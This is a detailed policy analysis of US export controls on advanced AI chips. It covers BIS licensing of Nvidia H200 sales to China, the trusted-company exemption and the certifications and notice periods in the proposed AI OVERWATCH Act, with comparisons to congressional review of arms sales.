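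The Senate bill would add an exemption for chips owned by a "trusted United States person", which in practice means an American company that BIS has approved. Such a company, or its subsidiary, could send covered chips to most of the world without the licence that section 742.6 requires, as long as it kept ownership and control of them once they were in operation. The bill would also waive section 744.23, which controls chips for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. The exemption would not apply to Hong Kong, Macau or any D:5 country. Restricted chips are a subset of covered chips, so the exemption would extend to Nvidia's strongest products.

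BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the detailed standards. The bill sets these minimum conditions:

- The company must have security standards for its buildings, networks and remote access, and for the repair and disposal of chips.
- It must have robust know-your-customer checks, meaning that it verifies who its customers are.
- It may not put a majority of the total TPP of its covered chips outside the United States.
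- Entities based in countries of concern, or doing most of their business there, may own no more than 10% of it in total, directly or indirectly.
- It must give preference to chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.
- It must show each year that it meets the first four conditions, through an audit or an attestation.

The last condition is weaker than it looks because the attestation can be the company's own signed statement. BIS could require an outside audit, but the bill does not oblige it to.

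The House version was looser. It had no know-your-customer condition, and it excluded only countries of concern from the exemption, so a trusted company could have shipped chips to Myanmar without a licence. Its ownership limit also lacked the word "aggregate", so a company could have argued that two Chinese investors with 8% each were both acceptable.

The bill's rule against keeping a majority abroad resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement to keep half at home, but the bill doesn't limit the share kept in any one country. A trusted company with 300,000 H200s could put 150,000 of them in Abu Dhabi under the bill, compared with 21,000 under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit.

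The exemption is harder to qualify for than the November rule's treatment of American companies, but it covers far more countries, including those in the Gulf. It may not become law. Banks's summary of the negotiated defence bill, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), lists the licence requirement and the ban on blanket approvals among the main provisions but does not mention trusted companies. The negotiated bill had not become law by 9 December 2026.

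### Companies that listed firms own between them

The parent test depends on there being one company at the top, so it works poorly when several Chinese firms share ownership and none of them is the parent. In September 2025, BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule, which would have caught many of these cases. Under the rule, a foreign company is subject to the same licence requirements as its owners if parties on the Entity List or certain other US blacklists together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. For example, if one listed firm owns 30% of a Malaysian company and another owns 25%, the rule treats the Malaysian company as though it were on the list too.

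The rule applied for only about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked to the same truce. The rule will come back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

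The suspension matters less for AI chips than for most other goods, because a subsidiary with a Chinese parent needs a licence for them anyway, and any Malaysian buyer has needed one since November 2026. The suspension leaves a gap in countries where chips otherwise need no licence. A joint venture in the Philippines with a local head office and several listed Chinese shareholders, but no Chinese parent, could fall outside every test. The Senate bill would not close this gap, because its only percentage limit on ownership applies to trusted American companies.

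### Four shipments

The table is for H200s shipped by an American exporter in December 2026 to buyers that are not on the Entity List. The last column covers only the licence that the Senate bill, as introduced, would require. The EAR would still apply as well.

| Shipment | Under the EAR now | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company's own data centre in Malaysia | No licence, if the exporter files the required reports | No licence; trusted status would also lift the EAR requirement for Malaysia |
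| A data centre in Malaysia with a Chinese parent | Licence, because of both the destination and the parent | Licence, because of the parent |
| A Singapore-owned reseller in Singapore, buying for stock | Licence, because of the destination | No licence for the sale to the reseller; licence if it resells to a Chinese company |
| A state-owned company in Abu Dhabi | Licence, because the country is in D:4 | No licence |

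Whether the American company needs a licence could change if it rents computing power to Chinese customers. Since November, a separate requirement has applied when a data centre provides them with more than 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H200s. The Senate bill's exemption does not waive that requirement, which BIS created seven months after senators introduced the bill.

An exporter selling to the Singapore reseller needs no licence under the November rule if the final recipient is a qualifying American company, but a reseller buying for stock cannot name one. The bill would require a licence only once a Chinese buyer appeared, and the seller would then be the reseller, which has the least reason to apply.

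Of the four, only the Chinese-owned data centre would need a licence by statute. The controls on resellers in South-East Asia and on the Gulf states would still depend on BIS, and a later administration could remove them as easily as this one introduced them. If the main worry is that the executive branch will trade controls away, the bill addresses it only for the rules on openly Chinese buyers, not for those on intermediaries.

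### Fewer licences for allies, or more

Chip companies argue that they lose sales because of licence requirements even when BIS would approve every application. A customer planning a data centre needs to know when its chips will arrive, and may prefer a supplier that does not need US government permission. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would push second-tier countries towards Chinese suppliers.

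For the closest allies, the industry has largely won this argument. A Japanese, German or Polish company with no Chinese parent can again buy advanced chips for use at home without a licence. The dispute is now about places such as Singapore, on which American policy is unsettled. The Senate bill would count Singapore as an allied country and require BIS to consider extending the trusted-company exemption to some allied countries. But the November rule puts Singapore among five countries with a higher risk of diversion.

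Supporters of wider licensing reply that the headquarters and parent tests catch only buyers who are honest about their ownership. Someone can register a company in Singapore within days, appoint a local director and order servers without mentioning China in any of the paperwork. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures gained support after revelations about Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials accuse one of its former executives of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. If the licence requirement covers the whole country, the buyer has to name an end user before the chips leave, and officials can check that name against intelligence that exporters don't have.

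This is a good argument for licensing resellers and new, little-known data-centre operators. It is weaker for licensing an established Thai bank or a Malaysian university, which would face the same paperwork as a shell company while an American cloud provider in the same country needed no licence. Local companies will see that as favouritism, with some justification. A vetting scheme open to foreign operators would address much of this complaint, but the Senate bill only calls for BIS to consider one.

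## How the Commerce Department decides an application today

The Commerce Department issues the licence, but three other departments can object, and a dispute among the departments can go up to the President. Few cases get that far. For sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the President instead announced the policy first, and officials then had to decide which buyers could have chips and how many.

### From filing to a decision

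An exporter files its application through SNAP-R, a BIS website. The application describes the chips, their value and their intended use, and names the buyer, the end user and any middlemen. Under part 750 of the EAR, BIS has nine days to decide the application on its own, return it as incomplete or refer it to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its legal grounds, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through the stages set out in President Clinton's Executive Order 12981 of 1995.

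| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First processing | BIS staff | 9 |
| Review by other departments | State, Defense and Energy send recommendations | 30 |
| Operating Committee for Export Policy | The chair, after hearing the departments | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
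| The President | The President | 5 to appeal |

These periods add up to 90 days, the official limit for deciding an application or sending it to the President. Many applications take longer because the clock stops, for example, while the exporter supplies missing information or embassy staff visit the buyer.

The chair of the Operating Committee, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, usually decides on licences without a vote. The decision stands unless another department appeals within five days, and the appeal has to come from an official in a Senate-confirmed post. A Pentagon analyst who thinks a sale is dangerous therefore has to persuade a senior political appointee to appeal. This arrangement helps exporters because no single department can hold up a sale indefinitely. Critics who think Commerce is too close to business see it as the main weakness of the process.

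If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must tell the applicant why and allow 20 days for a reply. After a final refusal, the applicant can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, currently Jeffrey Kessler.

An approval normally comes with conditions, which can limit the quantity, forbid resale or require regular reports. An exporter that breaks them violates the EAR even though BIS allowed the sale. When Commerce approved Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, it said that BIS would monitor whether the two companies met its security and reporting requirements, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). Some conditions have little to do with security. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reports that permissions for chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also required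 dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. Officials had to negotiate each of those cases separately, which takes far longer than applying standard terms.

### The H200 decision and the January 2026 rule

When President Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, he required that the US government receive 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia welcomed the decision and said that having Commerce vet commercial customers would "strike a thoughtful balance", according to Fortune (2025). FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, described the chip as six times more powerful than the other American chips allowed for sale in China. That is about right, since the H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's.

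Eleven days after the President announced H200 sales, Nvidia applied to send 445,000 of the chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Officials at State or Defense could still object to a particular buyer or quantity. But if they had tried to stop H200 sales altogether, their final appeal would have been to the President, who had already publicly supported the sales.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into the regulations on 15 January 2026. It now reviews applications to export chips under the rule's performance ceilings case by case instead of presuming denial, provided the exporter meets a list of conditions. In the bureau's press release, Kessler argued that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

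The change is narrower than it sounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for reexports, so a chip can't go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai on the easier terms. It has to enter the United States and leave again. BIS also kept the presumption for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, although American officials would find the Malaysian one easier to visit. (Beijing has been pushing the other way, and wants most of the licensed chips to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.)

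The exporter can show from its own records that it meets some of the conditions. It must tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers and explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. It must also show that the exports will not delay American orders, and that China will receive no more than half as much computing power from that chip model as is sold for use in the United States.

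An independent laboratory checks the chip's performance. The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the deal apart from its fee. It measures processing speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. Testing is a good safeguard against a manufacturer that ships a faster chip than it declared, but it does not affect what happens to the chips in China.

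The remaining conditions concern the buyer, and here the exporter mostly has to rely on what the buyer tells it:

- The chips must not go to a military or weapons end user, and no such user may have remote access to them.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it secures the building.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
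- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

The exporter may verify the conditions on rented computing power "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which means by asking the buyer. It can qualify for case-by-case review without having the certifications ready, as long as it commits to submitting them before shipment. BIS promised to check relevant parts of the certifications routinely but did not commit to a particular method. It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and estimated that the standard application takes about half an hour to fill in. That seems very low for nine certifications, several of which need supporting data from a company in China.

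Commerce has defended the rule as strict. In November 2026 it said applicants had to meet "significant additional national security-related requirements" to avoid a presumption of denial, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). As written, the rule does require H200 exporters to supply much more information than the ordinary application form does.

### The government's share of the proceeds

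The January rule does not mention the government's 25% share. The share has had two legal forms, and the second is much easier to defend.

The first was the 15% share of revenue from the H20 and MI308 sales of August 2025. Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected 15% or more but had published no regulation requiring it. The arrangement may break both ECRA's ban on licence fees and the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

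ECRA bans any fee charged "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. That wording is broad, and the companies had no reason to offer the 15% except to get the licences. The government could reply that the 15% was a share of later sales and had nothing to do with the cost of handling an application.

The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution allows the government to charge exporters for services, as long as the charge roughly matches the service. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the justices unanimously struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo, because cargo value is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a port. A charge of 15% of revenue, with no service in return beyond the licence itself, looks much more like a tax.

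The best defence of the payments, that Nvidia and AMD agreed to them, is not strong. The alternative was no licence, and courts have often refused to let officials use a permit to obtain what the Constitution forbids them to demand directly. The companies that owe the money have the clearest right to sue, but they may be reluctant to because they need the Commerce Department to approve their next application.

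The 25% share takes the form of the January 2026 import tariff on certain advanced chips, which the President set at 25% the day after BIS released its rule, as Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explained. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) noted that the tariff and the licensing rule use the same performance thresholds. The two measures work together as follows:

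1. TSMC makes an H200 in Taiwan for a Chinese customer.
2. The chip enters the United States, because the easier licensing terms apply only to exports from there, and the importer pays the tariff.
3. An American lab tests a sample from the batch.
4. The exporter ships the chip to China under its licence.

The Constitution bans duties on exports, but this duty is on an import. The President imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets him restrict imports that threaten national security. The duty is also separate from the licence application, so ECRA's ban on fees is harder to apply.

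A challenger could still argue that the government is taxing exports indirectly, since these chips are imported only to be exported again. The December 2025 announcement would help that argument, because the President described the money as a share of sales to China. Customs law also ordinarily refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are re-exported, so the scheme raises money only if importers can't claim that refund. The tariff is easier to defend legally than the 15% share, but it is unclear how a court would treat a tariff and a licensing rule designed to work together. Routing the chips through the United States also has a commercial drawback, as The Decoder reported that the need to import them from there had raised concerns in China about tampering.

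Even if the payment is legal, it gives the government a financial interest in approving applications. *US Approves Nvidia H200 GPU Sales to China with Conditions* put the price of an H200 at about $27,000, which would make the government's quarter share $6,750. If every chip that BIS approved for China by May 2026 had shipped at that price, the government would have collected about $5.9 billion. The licensing officers receive none of this money, but their superiors answer to a President who has presented it as a benefit to taxpayers.

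### The licence records of November 2026

Licence applications are normally confidential, but ECRA allows disclosure when withholding the information would be against the national interest. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this exception to publish records on H200 and MI325X sales to China. Mast had a political reason to publish them because he sponsored the House bill for stricter controls, but the figures come from BIS.

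Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26%, across 21 applications. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called this disclosure the most detailed public one in ECRA's history. The table uses the breakdown in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and counts subsidiaries with their parents.

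| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

These buyers account for 572,000 chips, which leaves about 308,000 for others. One of the others is ZTE, according to Reuters' *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips*. The telecommunications company pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran.

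The number 75,000 appears so often because US licensing terms limited each approved company to that many chips, as Quartz (2026) reported in May. The records show that Tencent and ByteDance each obtained 75,000 chips from Nvidia in their own names and another 75,000 from AMD through a wholly owned subsidiary. The effective limit for these two groups was therefore 150,000, whether BIS meant the cap to apply to each supplier or to each legal entity.

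The totals prompted disagreement over how strict BIS had been. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved "about one out of every four" and was clearly not agreeing to everything, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

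Rasgon's ratio is weaker evidence of strictness than it looks, because it counts chips rather than buyers. Nvidia applied to sell Tencent 445,000 chips and was approved for 75,000. BIS can cut the total sharply in this way without rejecting any buyers. An exporter that expects a cut also has a reason to ask for more than it needs. A better measure of scrutiny would be how many buyers BIS rejected and why. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals, but the published accounts focus on approvals.

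The more serious criticism is that Commerce approved sales to companies the Defense Department considers linked to the Chinese military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on the department's 2026 list of such companies, received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said this called into question whether Commerce had carried out "any serious national security review".

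The Pentagon's list mainly restricts defence contracts, and a company on it is not automatically a military end user under the EAR. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, but Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. BIS was entitled to disagree with the Pentagon about Tencent, and Defense had a chance to object when the applications came up for review. The accounts of the records do not show whether it did.

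Mast also pointed to two middlemen named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under sanctions. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD gave the risk of diversion as "low". Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved" sales to these firms. An embassy official could discover an empty office in an afternoon, and if nobody went to look, the review was poor even if every chip later reached its proper buyer.

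In response, Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year, that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. AMD said that it complied with US export control laws.

### How many of the approved chips arrived

The records don't show how many chips were delivered. The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped", so they predate deliveries. Later evidence gives only a rough idea of the number.

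On 14 July Kessler told the committee that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He also said Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of the applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. By late August the first deliveries had reached ByteDance and Tencent. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call.

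Sales then rose. According to Inquisitr, Nvidia reported in November that the H200 and related chips had brought in $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, or a tenth of the number BIS had approved. This estimate is rough because "related chips" may include other products, the price comes from an early report, and the figure leaves out AMD.

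Most of the gap probably exists because Beijing held back permission for its companies to buy, so BIS can take little credit for it. The small number delivered doesn't make BIS's decision to approve nearly 880,000 chips any better. If the decision was a mistake, China's reluctance to buy has hidden most of the consequences. The buyers could have placed larger orders under the same licences if Beijing had changed its mind. FDD pointed out that Kessler also did not rule out approving more sales.

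### Delay, staffing and unenforced conditions

The last formal annual report from BIS covers the 2023 fiscal year, when it handled nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them. Those applications cover every kind of controlled export, so the approval rate is a poor guide to decisions on AI chips. When Tom's Hardware reported on BIS in 2026, the agency had not released its reports for 2024 or 2025, and there was no official count of pending applications.

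Bloomberg has more recent numbers, based on government personnel data, LinkedIn profiles and agency records. It found that BIS had lost 101 employees since 2024, or 19% of its staff, which implies a fall from about 530 people to 430. The average time to process an application was 76 days in the first half of 2025, twice the 2023 average of 38 days. Under ECRA, the Commerce Secretary should make best efforts to decide within 30 days.

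H200 applications seem to have taken longer still. If the approval for Tencent came from the application that Nvidia filed on 19 December, the review could have lasted up to 143 days, past the 90-day limit. Exporters complain that they lose sales to such delays even when BIS approves the licence, because a customer with a building and power supply ready can't leave them idle for five months. The complaint is strongest for sales to friendly countries, where BIS approves most applications and the wait adds little security. It is weaker for the H200, because the government was deciding whether to let China, a strategic rival, buy better chips than before, and Chinese buyers were slow to take delivery anyway.

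Part of the delay comes from Kessler, the head of BIS. Bloomberg, which spoke to more than 20 people familiar with the agency, reported that he insisted on examining nearly every application himself and told companies to call him to get a licence approved. At the 2023 volume, spending five minutes on each application would take him about 3,200 hours a year, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Yet he pressed his staff to go faster on H200s for China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. All these sources are anonymous, and any who have left the agency or lost an argument there may have grievances. If they are right, an exporter's wait depends less on the risk of the sale than on whether Kessler wants it to go through.

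Those worried about security complain instead that the conditions look strict but nobody can enforce them. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, said in January that the caps on H200 exports might be hard to enforce, since Chinese companies had already found ways to get restricted chips. He called the policy "a Band-Aid". A critic quoted in Newser's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell Advanced AI Chips to China* doubted that the administration could stop Chinese cloud providers from "supporting nefarious uses". Meeks complained in July that BIS had not added a Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

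The rule's terms support this complaint. BIS can verify the performance of an H200 before it leaves the United States and count how many go to each buyer. It has no comparable way to learn who logs in to a data centre in Shanghai or where a model trained there is sent. BIS must discover that a buyer has broken its promises before it can respond by refusing the next licence or putting the company on the Entity List.

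More licensing officers would shorten the queue and could discover before approval that a buyer's office is empty. They could do much less to control what happens inside a Chinese data centre, because American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect one. For sales to China, BIS therefore has to put most of its effort into choosing which buyers to approve, and judging by the November records, it seems to have done this badly.

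## What Congress would add to the decision

Congress currently has no role in approving individual chip licences. BIS decides after consulting other departments, and the committees that oversee it usually learn the details later, as they did with the H200 records. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department, before approving a licence, to show two committees the application and vouch for the sale. S. 4456, which six senators introduced in April 2026, is the strictest version of the act, while the version in the defence bill appears much milder.

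### Cancelled licences and a freeze

On the day it became law, the U.S. Senate bill would cancel every licence for covered chips if the buyer was in a country of concern or had its headquarters or ultimate parent there. That would affect an American company's data centre in Shanghai as well as Tencent's. The bill has no grace period for chips already on their way and offers no compensation.

BIS had approved the export of nearly 880,000 H200 and MI325X chips to China by May 2026, and perhaps a tenth of them had arrived by November. Cancelling the rest would withdraw permission to sell about 790,000 chips, worth at most some $21 billion at the H200's early price of $27,000. The lost sales would be much smaller, because a licence doesn't guarantee a sale and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

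BIS would then have to freeze licensing for covered chips until 14 days after Commerce sent Congress the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy. During the freeze, it would have to refuse every application within one business day. Applicants normally get 20 days to answer a planned refusal, which the one-day deadline would make impossible. The House bill of December 2025, H.R. 6875, had the same freeze without that deadline.

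Commerce would write the strategy with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the White House science office. They would have to set out a plan to win the AI race, estimate China's production of AI chips in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and assess whether China would scale back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Much of the case for selling the H200 depends on that last question, because supporters hope sales would keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology.

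However, no licence would depend on the answer. Even if Commerce concluded that sales do nothing to slow China's chipmakers, BIS could still start considering applications two weeks later. The strategy would matter more as a record, because an official who later certified a sale as harmless would have to explain any conflict with their own department's strategy.

Once the freeze ended, each sale would need its own licence, because the bill bars general licences. BIS would still have to refuse every application for a restricted chip. Unlike many sanctions laws, the bill has no clause letting the President waive the ban in the national interest.

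### What officials would have to certify

For a covered chip that is not restricted, such as the H200, Commerce would send Congress the application, the proposed licence and its conditions, the number of chips and the name of the end user. It would also have to make four certifications and supply the analysis behind each:

- **End use:** there are "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer has not supported, and will not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly. The government must also have no information suggesting otherwise.
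- **Supply:** the licence will not harm the defence industrial base, including the supply of these chips and their main components to American buyers.
- **Computing lead:** the licence will not harm America's technology leadership or its advantage over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- **National security:** the licence will not harm it.

An official could almost never truthfully sign the end-use certification for a large Chinese technology company. The January 2026 rule mainly concerns who will use the chips, but this certification covers all the buyer's past and present activities. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military, so the government already has information that weighs against certifying them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence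 work. The bill requires Commerce to explain how the licence conditions deal with laws of this kind, but a condition forbidding Tencent to help the intelligence services wouldn't release it from its obligations under Chinese law. The certification might be possible for a foreign carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai, if American officials had some way to check what went on there.

Whether an official can make the supply certification depends on market conditions. Nvidia's H200 and Blackwell chips both need TSMC's advanced production lines and high-bandwidth memory, so making an H200 for China uses capacity that could serve an American customer. An official could make the certification for finished chips that no American buyer wanted. The House bill set a harder test by requiring enough of the main components to meet all American demand, which Commerce could not have certified while any American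 company was waiting for memory.

Whether an official could sign the computing-lead certification may depend on how the lead is measured. Suppose the United States has 10 units of computing power and China has 2. BIS then allows one unit to go to China while American buyers receive two, the ratio that the January rule requires for each chip model. The United States now has 12 units and China has 3. The gap has grown from 8 units to 9, but the United States has only four times as much computing power as China, down from five times. The official could sign only if the lead were measured as the gap rather than the ratio.

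Even the official who measured the gap would be using a comparison that favours the sale. If American buyers would have bought their two units anyway, refusing the Chinese sale would have left a gap of 10 units and a sixfold lead, so the sale makes both measures worse. Commerce could sign in good faith if it believed that each American chip would replace an equally powerful Chinese one, but then the sale would do little for China.

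Of the four certifications, the one on national security is the easiest to make because it is a matter of judgement. Someone who agrees with Kessler that controlled sales strengthen American technology could sign it honestly, and it would be hard to prove false. The House bill had no separate certification on national security.

The bill sets no penalty for a false or careless certification. ECRA also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a critic would find it hard to sue. The committees would have to respond through hearings, budgets or another law.

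Read literally, the April bill would come close to banning H200 sales to Chinese companies, but the version that Banks placed in the Senate's defence bill in July has different certifications. According to Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Commerce would certify that exports of less advanced AI chips will not:

- undermine American supply or divert the world's chipmaking capacity
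- violate existing controls on end users and end uses
- help unauthorised parties gain remote access.

An official should be able to sign the certification on existing controls for any application that BIS could lawfully approve. Certifying remote access would be harder, since American officials can't see who logs in to a data centre in Shanghai. But Banks's list omits the broad tests on military support and the national lead in computing power. He says the measure would codify the controls in the H200 rule. If the final wording does that, BIS could keep licensing H200s, with more paperwork and with Congress watching.

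### Thirty days' notice, or sixty

Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to wait at least 30 days after the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee received the papers before issuing a licence. The wait would be 60 days for anything Commerce submitted from 10 July to 7 September, which includes the August recess, when most members are away.

A one-day difference in when Commerce sends the papers can move the earliest licence date by about a month. If Commerce sent them on 9 July, BIS could issue the licence on 8 August, but if it sent them on 10 July, the earliest date would be 8 September. Papers sent on 7 September would hold up a licence until 6 November, but papers sent on 8 September would hold it up only until 8 October. An official with a file ready in late August would therefore have reason to wait until 8 September to send it, because BIS could then issue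 the licence sooner.

An extra month is a modest delay when reviews have already taken up to 143 days. It would apply only to sales to countries of concern, so the complaint about making friendly customers wait does not apply. The committees' staff should also be able to manage the caseload, since BIS expected about 100 applications a year under the January rule, or about two a week.

### The versions compared

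The last column combines Banks's July summary with December press reports on the negotiated text.

| Step | Existing rule | H.R. 6875, December 2025 | S. 4456, April 2026 | Defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences already approved | Stay valid | End on enactment | End on enactment | Banks's summary mentions no cancellation |
| Freeze on new licences | None | Until 14 days after a strategy reaches Congress | The same, with refusals within one business day | Requires a strategy; the summary mentions no freeze |
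| General licences | BIS may issue them | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Strongest chips for China | Presumption of denial, which BIS can change | No separate ban | Always refused, with no end date | Blackwell chips barred for 18 months |
| H200 and similar chips for China | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions | Three certifications by Commerce | Four certifications by Commerce | Certifications on supply, existing controls and remote access |
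| Notice to Congress before approval | None | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in late summer | Certification before approval |
| Joint resolution to block a licence | No special procedure | Yes, with a fast track in the Senate | No special procedure | The summary mentions none |

The most important change is in the ban on the strongest chips. A news article on Banks's website, *Tech* (2026), reported in July that the defence bill's version would cut the ban from two years to 18 months, though S. 4456 had set no end date. If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would run until June 2028. Trump would then have seven months left in office, so the administration whose discretion the bill is meant to limit would decide whether to continue the ban.

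### Whether Congress could block a licence

H.R. 6875 would have stopped BIS from issuing a licence if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within 30 days. The Senate bill kept the notice but not this power to block. Public descriptions of the negotiated text do not show which approach it took. Shepardson and Freifeld describe the measure as giving Congress power over advanced chip exports, which could mean either a vote or only a right to see applications first. Banks mentions only certification.

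A joint resolution differs little in practice from an ordinary bill. Both chambers must pass it, and the President can then sign or veto it. A President whose own officials had proposed the licence would probably veto the resolution, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

The House bill's deadline would make this even harder. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a resolution, so Congress would have to pass one by about the eighteenth day to be sure of having any time to override a veto before the thirtieth. After the thirtieth day, BIS could issue the licence, although Congress could still pass an ordinary law against the sale.

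The clause mainly adds a vote in the Senate. It uses a procedure from the arms export act of 1976, under which senators can force a resolution out of committee and opponents cannot filibuster it. Without that procedure, the majority leader could decline to schedule a vote. The clause does less in the House of Representatives, where a resolution gets priority only after the committee has approved it, so a chairman who supported a sale could keep the resolution from reaching the floor.

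### What arms sales suggest

Congress has reviewed large arms sales in this way for half a century. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive branch to notify Congress before such a sale, usually 30 days ahead, or 15 for NATO members and a few other close partners. Congress could originally stop a sale by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President cannot veto.

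The Supreme Court ended that arrangement in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and the government agreed to let him remain in the United States. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse such decisions, and the House reversed this one in 1975. The Court held by seven votes to two that Congress could change someone's legal rights only by following the Constitution's procedure for making law, which requires passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. Congress amended the arms export law in 1986 to require a joint resolution, and H.R. 6875 also requires one.

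According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted by large margins against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one short of the required two-thirds. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate did not come close to overriding him.

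The formal power has had some effect despite that record. The Stingers never went to Saudi Arabia in that sale, and presidents have changed or delayed sales to avoid losing a vote. Members also have informal influence, because the State Department usually shows a proposed sale to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees before it gives formal notice, and by custom it waits if one of them objects. Such objections delayed the sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey for years. The custom is not binding, and administrations occasionally ignore it.

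The chip bill would require notice to Congress, but BIS has no custom of waiting when a committee chairman objects, as there is for arms sales, and it might never develop one. On the other hand, the arms export law lets the President skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as Trump did for the 2019 sales, and neither chip bill has an equivalent clause.

Secrecy would weaken the committees' influence. The government usually publishes its formal notices of major arms sales, so newspapers and campaigners can pressure members during the review. Chip applications would reach the committees in confidence. A committee could publish them under the national-interest exception that Mast used for the H200 records, but the bill would not require it to.

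### How the bill reached the defence package

Mast introduced H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. All six original cosponsors were fellow Republicans. Reuters reported in January that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attempt by Trump's opponents to undermine his authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved a version of the bill that month, with support from both parties.

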